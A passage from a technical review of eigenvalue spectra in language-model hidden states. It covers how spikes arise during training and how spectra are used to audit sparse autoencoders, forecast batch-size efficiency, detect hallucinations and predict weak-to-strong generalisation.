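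Tokens that fit the same contexts, such as "cup" and "glass", probably have similar mean hidden states. A few coarse distinctions between types of token might therefore account for more variance than any single token does.

In image classifiers trained for a very long time, the states of each class can shrink almost to a single point, which researchers call neural collapse. A language model that predicts well can't collapse its states this fully, because texts with the same next token can require different probabilities. Suppose two texts both continue with "cup", but the first requires probabilities of 0.5 for "cup" and 0.4 for "glass", and the second requires 0.95 and 0.01. The logit of "cup" must then exceed that of "glass" by ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 in the first text and by ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 in the second. Since both texts use the same unembedding rows, their hidden states have to differ.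 The variation among states with the same next token is therefore partly information about the prediction.

### Why strong directions grow faster

Word frequencies and groups of texts explain which eigenvalues a finished model might have, but not how those eigenvalues develop during training. Li and colleagues study that development in a small model trained by gradient descent on the usual prediction loss. The model multiplies its input by one matrix to get a feature vector f, then multiplies f by a second matrix W to get the logits.

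The case with a single number in place of each matrix shows the main effect. The logit is then w × f. The gradient for f contains the factor w, and the gradient for w contains the factor f. If both start at the same value s, they stay equal, and

ds/dt = gs,

where g depends on the remaining prediction error. The larger s already is, the faster it grows.

Li and colleagues prove the matrix version. If the two matrices start balanced (FᵀF = WWᵀ, where F is the table of feature vectors), they stay balanced and share the same directions and singular values. Each singular value then grows at a rate proportional to its size, with its own factor g. At the start of training, the number of examples in the most common class limits how large g can be, and the model learns common tokens first.

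A spectrum becomes more unequal only if its singular values grow by different factors. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow tenfold, the first direction still has four times the variance of the second. But if two singular values start at 0.01 and grow exponentially at rates g = 2 and g = 1, they reach about 0.55 and 0.07 after two units of time, and the first direction then has about 55 times the variance of the second. As the predictions improve, g falls towards zero and the growth stops.

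In simulations, the model goes through three stages:

1. The features of the common classes separate, and the main directions of the features and weights line up.
2. The features spread out, the predictions for common classes become more confident, and the effective rank rises.
3. The rare classes separate too. There are no unused dimensions left for them, so the model reuses existing directions, mainly the strongest one. The effective rank falls.

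This pattern appeared only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. When Li and colleagues removed either condition, the features only spread out and then levelled off. Language models normally meet both conditions because they have a few thousand dimensions, tens of thousands of tokens and very unequal token frequencies.

The proofs require a linear model and inputs that are perpendicular to one another, so that learning about one example doesn't directly affect the others. Li and colleagues call the assumption about inputs unrealistic. The model also has no attention or stacked layers. It explains how the variance can spread out and then concentrate, but it doesn't predict how many spikes a transformer should have or whether a gap should separate them from the other eigenvalues.

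### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues found a similar sequence in real models. They measured last-token states at many points during the training of Pythia models and of OLMo-2 models, which were trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They used the same web texts each time, so the changes in these states came from the models.

In the first phase, while the learning rate was rising to its full value, the effective rank fell quickly. It then rose two- to threefold in a phase that Li and colleagues call "entropy-seeking". In a third, "compression-seeking" phase, it fell again, and the variance became more concentrated in the leading directions. The loss declined almost steadily throughout. In OLMo-2-7B, the effective rank later rose and fell again, so there may be more than three phases.

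To find out what the models were learning, Li and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of a simple lookup method, which finds the longest string of recent tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever usually followed it there. The matching string was at most four tokens long in 72 per cent of their test cases, so the comparison mainly measures knowledge of short phrases. Pythia's agreement with the lookup method rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

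Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose mostly during the compression. Li and colleagues think this is because TriviaQA requires information from further back in the text.

During training, SciQ accuracy correlated with effective rank at between −0.62 and −0.89, depending on the model. But successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. SciQ accuracy also improved during the expansion, when effective rank was rising, so a lower effective rank can't be what makes a model better at SciQ. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

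The phases also don't show when spikes appear, because the effective rank can fall whether one eigenvalue grows or the whole spectrum becomes steeper.

Macocco and colleagues found that Pythia-12B predicted common words too often very early in training. We would expect this if gradient descent learns common tokens first, and it does fit the early part of the sequence.

### What changes after pretraining

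Developers usually train a model further before releasing it. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, through three stages of this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it receives a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example in mathematics.

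The effective rank rose during fine-tuning and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest that DPO raised it because the DPO loss has the same form as the losses that train image models to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, and those losses also tend to raise the effective rank.

In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2-1B from different points in its pretraining on the same conversations. Versions with more pretraining did better on similar conversations but worse on a different set of instructions. When an automatic judge compared them with versions fine-tuned on that other set, their win rate fell from 14 to 9 per cent with more pretraining. The effective rank before fine-tuning also rose with pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

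Li and colleagues used problems from the American Mathematics Competitions to measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's pass@16 had risen but its pass@256 had fallen.

Both results can be true if training makes a model more reliable on some problems and less likely to find unusual solutions to others. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt. Its average pass@16 is 28 per cent and its average pass@256 is 99 per cent. If training raises the chance to 50 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, both averages become about 50 per cent.

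Li and colleagues measured the effective rank on web text and the variety of answers on mathematics problems, so their results don't show that the model lost variety because its hidden states occupied fewer dimensions. Reinforcement learning may have caused both changes separately. One could test this by restoring the lost variance without changing anything else and checking whether pass@256 recovers.

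### How spikes pass through layers

Mathematicians can calculate the spectra of simpler networks exactly. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, studied how a spike in the input, such as one caused by the difference between two classes, passes through fully connected layers with random weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies an activation function to every coordinate.

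Let b be the average slope of the activation function, scaled so that its output has variance 1. In very wide layers, a spike with eigenvalue λ enters the next layer as

b²λ + (1 − b²).

If b² = 0.8, an eigenvalue of 5 becomes 4.2 after one layer, 3.56 after two and 1.43 after ten. Narrower layers add noise, so the weakened spike eventually disappears into the bulk. If b = 0, the spike disappears after one layer.

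Training can reverse this decay in alignment. After 50 steps of gradient descent, the leading eigenvector could become more closely aligned with the class labels from one layer to the next. The decay is also likely to be weaker in transformers, even untrained ones, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

### Spikes from a single gradient step

Gradient descent can also create a spike where there was none. Wang and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer, whose output is close to zero before training. The error on each example is then roughly the negative of its label y. Every neuron's weights therefore move along the same direction, the average of y times the input x, and only the size of the move differs between neurons. This adds a matrix with a single direction to the random weights:

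W ≈ W₀ + (ηb/n) Xᵀy aᵀ,

where η is the total learning rate over the first few steps, n is the number of training examples, X holds the inputs and a holds the neurons' output weights. If the added part is strong enough, the hidden states on new examples have one separate eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is partly aligned with the correct labels.

The new direction is only an estimate, however. If the labels depend on one direction of the input, its squared cosine with the learned direction is

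b*² / (b*² + (d/n)(1 + s²)),

where b* is the average slope of the function that produces the labels and s² is the variance of the label noise. With b*² = 0.8, d = 1,600, n = 2,000 and no label noise, this is 0.5. Half of the squared length of the learned direction therefore comes from chance correlations in the training data. With 20,000 examples, the squared cosine rises to 0.91.

A larger step also changes the bulk. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single large step alters the whole shape of the feature spectrum, including its tail. Inputs that lie far along the learned direction push the neurons into a different part of the activation function, which changes how they respond to everything else in the input. So one spike in the weights can produce a spike in the hidden states' spectrum and also make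 the bulk look less like the Marchenko–Pastur curve.

### Spikes without useful information

Some spikes come from the architecture alone. In *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026) find that one layer with random weights can turn pure noise into hidden states with two eigenvalues separate from the bulk.

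Curvature in the activation function causes the two large eigenvalues. If a neuron's activation function curves upwards on average, larger positive and negative inputs raise its mean output. Neurons with longer weight vectors therefore have higher averages over all examples, which gives the features a non-zero mean and produces one of the large eigenvalues. Subtracting each coordinate's mean would remove it. The other arises because longer input vectors raise the average output of all neurons together. This effect varies between examples, so subtracting the means doesn't remove it.

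These spikes appear only if the activation function's curvature is large enough compared with its slope. Cranston and colleagues show that GELU, a common activation function in language models, doesn't meet this condition. Transformers also normalise the input vectors to each feed-forward component, which removes most differences in their length. This effect is therefore unlikely to explain spikes in a language model.

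A spike that reflects real structure in the data may still be useless for the task. Cranston and colleagues use data with four clusters at the corners of a square, where opposite corners have the same label. With a moderate signal and random weights, the leading eigenvectors can reveal the clusters but contain no information about the labels. If the signal is much stronger, one eigenvector aligns with the labels, but its eigenvalue isn't the largest.

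Training can create spikes that are unrelated to the target. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) examines a two-layer network whose target depends on only a few directions of the input. It separates the first-layer weights into a part along those directions and a part that responds only to irrelevant input. Stochastic gradient descent, which here updates the weights after every example, creates spikes in the irrelevant part.

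Training produces a few large eigenvalues because all neurons share the same prediction error. Suppose two neurons have output weights of 1 and 2 and the same slope. At every step, the second neuron's weights change by twice as much as the first neuron's, along the same random input direction. The direction differs from step to step, but the ratio of 1 to 2 stays roughly the same. Over many steps, the two neurons' responses to irrelevant input become correlated, and correlated responses produce a large eigenvalue.

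In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons and 2,000 steps, the largest eigenvalue of the irrelevant part reached about 63, while the edge before training was 4. Per neuron, this eigenvalue was only 5.5 per cent of the variance of the irrelevant weights but about 40 per cent of the variance of the useful weights.

These spikes add random variation to the network's predictions. When Demir and Doğan kept the irrelevant directions fixed during training, the test error was lower. But this also stopped the irrelevant weights from growing, so removing the spikes may not be the only reason for the improvement. The same directions might be relevant in a different task.

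### Which results apply to transformers

Most of the exact results come from networks with one or two layers, so they show how training can produce a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, but they don't establish that this is how it happens in a language model.

| Explanation | Evidence from transformers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal word frequencies | Spectra from the feed-forward layers of a small GPT-2 | A test on final-layer states |
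| Groups of texts with the same next token | None for the leading eigenvectors | A comparison of eigenvectors with group means |
| Faster growth of strong directions | Similar phases in OLMo-2 and Pythia | Transformers trained without one of the two conditions |
| Spikes that pass through random layers | None | A version with attention and a residual stream |
| Spikes from one or a few gradient steps | None | Hidden-state spectra from the first steps of training |
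| Spikes from curved activation functions | None | A check on untrained transformers |
| Spikes in irrelevant directions | None | A way to identify irrelevant directions in text |

Training a model on bytes instead of words would test two of the explanations. With 1,024 dimensions, the model would have more dimensions than possible next tokens, of which there are only 256. If the large eigenvalues come from hidden states grouping by next token, at most 255 directions should stand out, and the spectrum might drop after them. If the effective rank falls late in training because a model has fewer dimensions than possible next tokens, it should not fall in the byte model.

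## What can the spectrum be used for?

Researchers have used the spectra of hidden states to check interpretability tools, forecast how efficiently a model will train, detect hallucinations, and predict how well a strong model will learn from a weaker one's labels. The first use has the strongest evidence. None of these uses strictly requires spikes that stand apart from a bulk, although some explanations of why they work do require them.

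### Checking sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates a hidden state x as

x ≈ μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … ,

where μ is the mean state, each d is a feature of length 1, and nearly all the coefficients z are zero. The hope is that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic. In the experiments of Delisle and Tan, an autoencoder has four times as many features as the state has dimensions, and at most 64 can be active for any token.

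Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the variance it explains, and a feature by how much worse the model's predictions get without it. A dominant first principal component distorts both measures.

To see the effect on explained variance, let w₁ be the PC1 share. If the autoencoder misses a fraction e₁ of the variance along PC1 and a fraction e₂ of the variance in all other directions, it misses a total of

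e = w₁e₁ + (1 − w₁)e₂.

Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

e₂/e ≈ 1/(1 − w₁).

If PC1 has 90 per cent of the variance, for example, an autoencoder that explains 98 per cent of the total misses 20 per cent of the variance outside PC1. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1. The true error was about 890 times the reported one, which corresponds to a PC1 share of 99.89 per cent. The formula was accurate to within 0.2 per cent in every model they measured.

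### Features that change from run to run

Delisle and Tan also trained each autoencoder several times with different random seeds. They counted a feature as recurring if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature from another run. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features did not recur. Among 50 randomly chosen features, only 19 to 27 would not recur.

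This happens because there are many ways to reconstruct PC1. Suppose PC1 is the axis (1, 0) and the state to reconstruct is (10, 0). A single feature along (1, 0) with a coefficient of 10 reconstructs it exactly. So do two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a coefficient of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. Many other pairs would also work, and different runs end up with different ones. Removing the first feature of this pair leaves (5, −6.67), which has a large component outside PC1. The feature then looks important, even though another run might not contain it.

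To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-ranked feature that lay outside PC1. In four models, this caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage that removing the whole feature did.

The coefficients in the example add up to 10 for the single feature and 16.7 for the pair, so a penalty on their sum should favour the single feature. In GPT-2, this penalty raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The number of partly aligned features also rose, from 65 to 1,307 per run, and 72 per cent of them now recurred, so the penalty did not simply replace the combinations with one feature along PC1. The example therefore explains why the features differ between runs better than it explains why the penalty helps.

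Delisle and Tan's main repair is to subtract each state's component along PC1, train the autoencoder on the rest, and add the component back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the recurring share of the top-50 features from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. It also reduced the error outside PC1 by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5 per cent in the other models. For an existing autoencoder, excluding the features partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking works about as well.

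The final layer may not need the repair. In Pythia-1.4B, only 8 per cent of the top-50 features recurred at layer 12, where PC1 dominates, but 96 per cent recurred at the final block, where PC1's share is 11 per cent. For the final block, the formula gives a factor of 1/0.89 = 1.12, so the reported error would be nearly right too. Because both layers belong to the same model, the comparison is good evidence that PC1 causes the instability, though Delisle and Tan report it only for Pythia-1.4B.

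The problem's severity depends on how one measures importance. Delisle and Tan normally set a feature's coefficient to zero. When they instead replaced it with a value from another token where the feature was active, 83 per cent of GPT-2's top-50 features recurred without the repair, but only 27.5 per cent of Pythia-1.4B's did. The repair's practical benefits also vary. In one test, they tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five of its top-ranked features. The repair raised the success rate from 0 to 37.5 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 2 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' features to recognise topic or sentiment did about equally well with and without the repair.

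Many publicly released autoencoders avoid most of the problem because their developers normalise the states or leave out extreme ones. In Qwen Scope, a set of autoencoders for Qwen models, the error outside PC1 was typically about 99 times the total error when Delisle and Tan included every token. When they left out the 0.8 per cent of states with extreme lengths, as the developers had done in training, the two errors were almost equal.

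### Forecasting training efficiency

Models trained with different batch sizes can have different spectra even at the same loss. Liu and colleagues found this difference with two optimisers, Adam and Muon, and it was larger with Muon. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, which makes the comparison fair but means the learning rate may cause some of the difference.

They then tested whether the spectrum early in training could predict which batch size would need the fewest tokens to reach a given loss. Within a model design, runs with a steeper early tail generally needed more tokens. The rank correlation between slope and tokens averaged 0.97 within the 12-layer designs and was 0.93 when they combined the designs. It averaged 0.95 in the 36- and 48-layer models.

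A simplified linear model may explain why. Suppose it learns the j-th direction at a rate proportional to j to the power −q. Early in training, the amount learned is proportional to this rate, and the variance is proportional to the square of that amount. The tail then has a slope of p + 2q, where p describes how quickly the target declines with rank. If p = 0.2, a slope of 0.6 means q = 0.2, and a slope of 1.0 means q = 0.4. If two runs with these slopes learn direction 100 equally fast, direction 400 takes 4^0.2 = 1.32 times as long as direction 100 in the run with slope 0.6, and 4^0.4 = 1.74 times as long in the run with slope 1.0. The run with the flatter tail therefore finishes sooner if the later directions are needed.

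The correlations look less impressive once one counts the runs behind them. Each 12-layer design had six batch sizes, and each larger one had four. For n runs, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)).

Swapping two neighbouring runs in an otherwise perfect order lowers the rank correlation to 0.94 for six runs and 0.8 for four. Three four-run designs in perfect order and one with a single such swap would therefore average 0.95. Four runs in random order have a one-in-six chance of being in perfect order or having just one neighbouring pair swapped, while six runs have a one-in-120 chance. The same pattern appears in many 12-layer designs, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but these designs are not independent because each one builds on the one before.

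A good forecast could still save a lot of computing. If six batch sizes each need about the same amount of training, running them all to the end takes six full runs. Stopping all of them at 20 per cent and finishing only the most promising one takes the equivalent of 6 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 2 full runs.

Liu and colleagues found that the forecast was usually most accurate when made after about 20 per cent of training. In three of the 12-layer designs, the correlation was strongly negative at first, so someone who measured too early would have chosen the wrong batch size. In three others, the correlation fell back towards 0.5 after its peak. Raw slopes can't be compared between designs, so Liu and colleagues rescaled them before combining them, setting each design's smallest slope to 0 and its largest to 1.

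Their robustness checks cover the timing, the random seed and the layer, but they don't test whether the loss at the same early point would rank the batch sizes equally well. That comparison matters because the loss is already available during training. Their target is also the loss on web text, so a forecast that training will need fewer tokens does not predict better performance on other tasks.

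Liu and colleagues also use spectra to sort improvements in model design by their effect on them. For example, giving the embedding and unembedding separate weights mainly shifted the leading eigenvalues of the hidden states, while limiting attention to nearby tokens mainly changed the spectrum of the gradients. They sorted the improvements after seeing the results, so the method has yet to predict the effect of a new design.

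### Detecting hallucinations

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they state something false or unsupported as if it were true. The method in *EigenTrack* tries to detect this while the model is still writing:

1. For each new token, join the hidden states from several layers into one long vector.
2. Stack the vectors of the most recent tokens, typically 25 to 50 of them, and compute the eigenvalues of their second-moment matrix.
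3. Summarise the eigenvalues in 22 numbers, such as the entropy of their shares, the ratios between neighbouring eigenvalues and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur curve.
4. Feed these numbers, token by token, into a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps and estimates whether the model is hallucinating.

The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen factual one. Guessing gives 0.5. The method reached 0.842, 0.861 and 0.894 on Llama models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The best competing method, which uses the eigenvalues of attention patterns, reached 0.871 on the largest model.

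It is less clear what the detector recognises. The experiment produced hallucinations by pairing passages with unrelated questions, and factual answers by pairing passages with their own questions. Another language model then judged the answers. A detector could therefore do well by picking up mismatches between question and passage, even if it couldn't distinguish true statements from false ones. A better test would use only questions that fit their passages and compare the model's correct answers with its incorrect ones.

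The noise baseline is also very unlike real text at this sample size. Suppose the method joins four layers with 4,096 dimensions each and uses the 30 most recent tokens, so that c = 16,384/30 ≈ 546. For noise of variance 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts 30 eigenvalues between about 500 and 594, and the rest equal to zero. The 30 vectors would be almost perpendicular to one another and almost equal in length, and the largest eigenvalue would be less than 4 per cent of the sum of all the eigenvalues.

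Consecutive states in real text are much more alike than that, and the method doesn't subtract their mean. If the 30 vectors had the same length and every pair had a cosine of 0.5, the largest eigenvalue would be 52 per cent of the total. The spectra of factual and hallucinated answers would both be far from the noise curve, and the distance would mainly measure how similar the recent states are. That could still be a useful signal, but it wouldn't mean the model's internal activity had turned into noise.

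*EigenTrack* justifies the noise baseline by arguing that LayerNorm helps make the activations roughly isotropic. But LayerNorm normalizes each vector separately, so coordinates that are correlated across vectors can remain correlated.

The published accounts also disagree about what happens to the spectrum during a hallucination. According to *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, it moves closer to noise, with higher entropy and smaller gaps between eigenvalues. *EigenTrack* also reports higher entropy, but its theory is that hallucinations create spikes, which lower the entropy and widen the gaps. Ettori describes hallucination in one place as a collapse towards randomness and in another as a few correlated directions emerging from the noise.

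*EigenTrack* also reports that hallucinated answers have larger leading eigenvalues, which seems to contradict their higher entropy. Both can be true if all the eigenvalues grow. Suppose a factual answer has eigenvalues of 60, 20, 10 and 10, and a hallucinated one has 70, 50, 40 and 40. The hallucinated answer's largest eigenvalue is bigger, but its share of the total is 35 per cent instead of 60, and the entropy is 1.36 instead of 1.09. Ettori's formula adds up the raw sizes of the leading eigenvalues, not their shares, so a larger sum doesn't mean that the variance is more concentrated.

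The hidden states may simply be longer during hallucinations. The sum of all the eigenvalues is the average squared length of the vectors, so longer vectors would raise that sum. *EigenTrack* reports a higher median eigenvalue, which fits this explanation, and finds that the mean or sum of the eigenvalues often appears in the most informative sets of three features, which also fits. Comparison with a detector that used only the average length would show how much the rest of the spectrum adds.

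### Predicting how well a strong model learns from a weak one

A small model can learn a task from correct labels and then label new examples to train a larger model. The larger model sometimes becomes more accurate than its teacher, even though some of the teacher's labels are wrong. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation and study it partly as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

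Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain when this works by looking at which mistakes the strong model is able to copy. They treat training as linear regression on fixed hidden states and assume that only each model's "principal" directions, those that a sample estimates reliably, affect its answers to new examples. Let y be the list of n correct labels. The matrix P_w keeps roughly the part of y that the weak model can reproduce from its principal directions, and P_s does the same for the strong model. The weak model's errors are then about (I − P_w)y, and the strong model copies only the part that it can express itself. Compared with learning from correct labels, its predictions change by an average squared amount of about

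‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n.

One of their examples shows how the strong model can outperform the weak model that trains it. Suppose the label y has variance 1 and the weak model's only useful feature is √0.6 y + √0.4 ζ, where ζ is independent noise of variance 1. Its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, so its error is 0.4y − 0.49ζ, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The strong model's useful feature is y itself. From the weak model's predictions it learns the 0.6y term but not the noise term, because it has no feature that corresponds to ζ. Its error on new examples is therefore 0.4y, with a mean square of 0.16.

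The example uses a spiked covariance model, in which each network has one strong direction (the spike) and many weak noise directions (the bulk). The spike contains what the model can generalise. The bulk has so many directions that the strong model can use them to match the weak labels perfectly on the training examples, including the ζ part. Fitting the teacher's errors in this way does little harm on new examples, because the noise there is different.

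This example requires far more dimensions than the square of the number of training examples, and real hidden states have too few. With 1,000 examples, they would need far more than a million dimensions, but language models have a few thousand. The theorem doesn't require a spiked model, though. It also covers spectra in which every direction counts as principal, provided that the total variance is only a small multiple of the largest eigenvalue and no state is extremely long. A power law with α = 1 over 4,096 dimensions has no gap, but its total variance is only 8.9 times its largest eigenvalue, so it could qualify.

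Xue and colleagues turn the theorem into a forecast that doesn't use the correct labels. They compute the largest singular value of P_s(I − P_w), which measures how much of the weak model's errors the strong model could copy in the worst case. For each strong model, they varied the weak one:

| Task | Strong model | Weak models | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | A linear layer on top |
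| Moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | A linear layer on top |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | The whole model |

The strong model's error was larger when the measure was larger in all three settings. The measure also tracked the error in cases where the weak model's size did not, such as when a small model had trained for longer than a larger one.

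The Qwen-7B results come closest to ordinary use, but they also depend most on the choice of settings. For each data set, Xue and colleagues tried up to 98 combinations of a variance cutoff and two regularisation strengths, and reported the one with the best correlation. Choosing that combination requires knowing the errors that the method is supposed to predict, so these results are not yet forecasts. But even the worst combinations gave rank correlations of around 0.6, which is a clear relationship for 28 models.

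These results provide little evidence about spikes in the final layer. For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues used activations from the whole network because last-layer states worked less well, and they selected single coordinates with high variance instead of eigenvectors. Their experiments test the forecast but don't compare the spiked model with the eigenvalues of real hidden states.

### Which uses need separate spikes

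| Use | What the spectrum must provide | What a gap would add |
|---|---|---|
| Checking sparse autoencoders | A large PC1 share | Confidence that setting aside one direction is enough |
| Forecasting training efficiency | Tail slopes that differ between runs | Nothing, because the fit starts at rank 100 or later |
| Detecting hallucinations | Different spectra for factual and hallucinated answers | Support for the explanation based on noise and spikes |
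| Predicting learning from weak labels | Directions that a sample estimates reliably | A clear place to separate principal directions from the rest |

For sparse autoencoders, the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is the same whether PC1 is a separate spike or the start of a power law, but removing PC1 may not work equally well in both cases. If a single spike above a flat bulk has half of the variance, removing it leaves no dominant direction. In a power law with α = 1.7 over 100 dimensions, PC1 also has about half of the variance, but once it is removed, the next direction has 31 per cent of what remains. Features along that direction could still hide errors in the others, though to a smaller extent.

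For weak-to-strong prediction, a gap between the spikes and the bulk would make the choice of cutoff matter less. Suppose there are 20 spikes with an eigenvalue of 1 above a bulk at 0.01. Any cutoff between 1 and 100 per cent of the largest eigenvalue keeps the same 20 directions. In a power law with α = 1, a cutoff of 5 per cent keeps 20 directions and a cutoff of 0.1 per cent keeps 1,000. Xue and colleagues used these two cutoffs for the strong and weak text-embedding models.

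Their formula also doesn't subtract the mean, which can affect the result more than either shape does. In the earlier example where the mean produced an eigenvalue of 1,025 and all the others were 1, a 5 per cent cutoff would keep only the direction of the mean.
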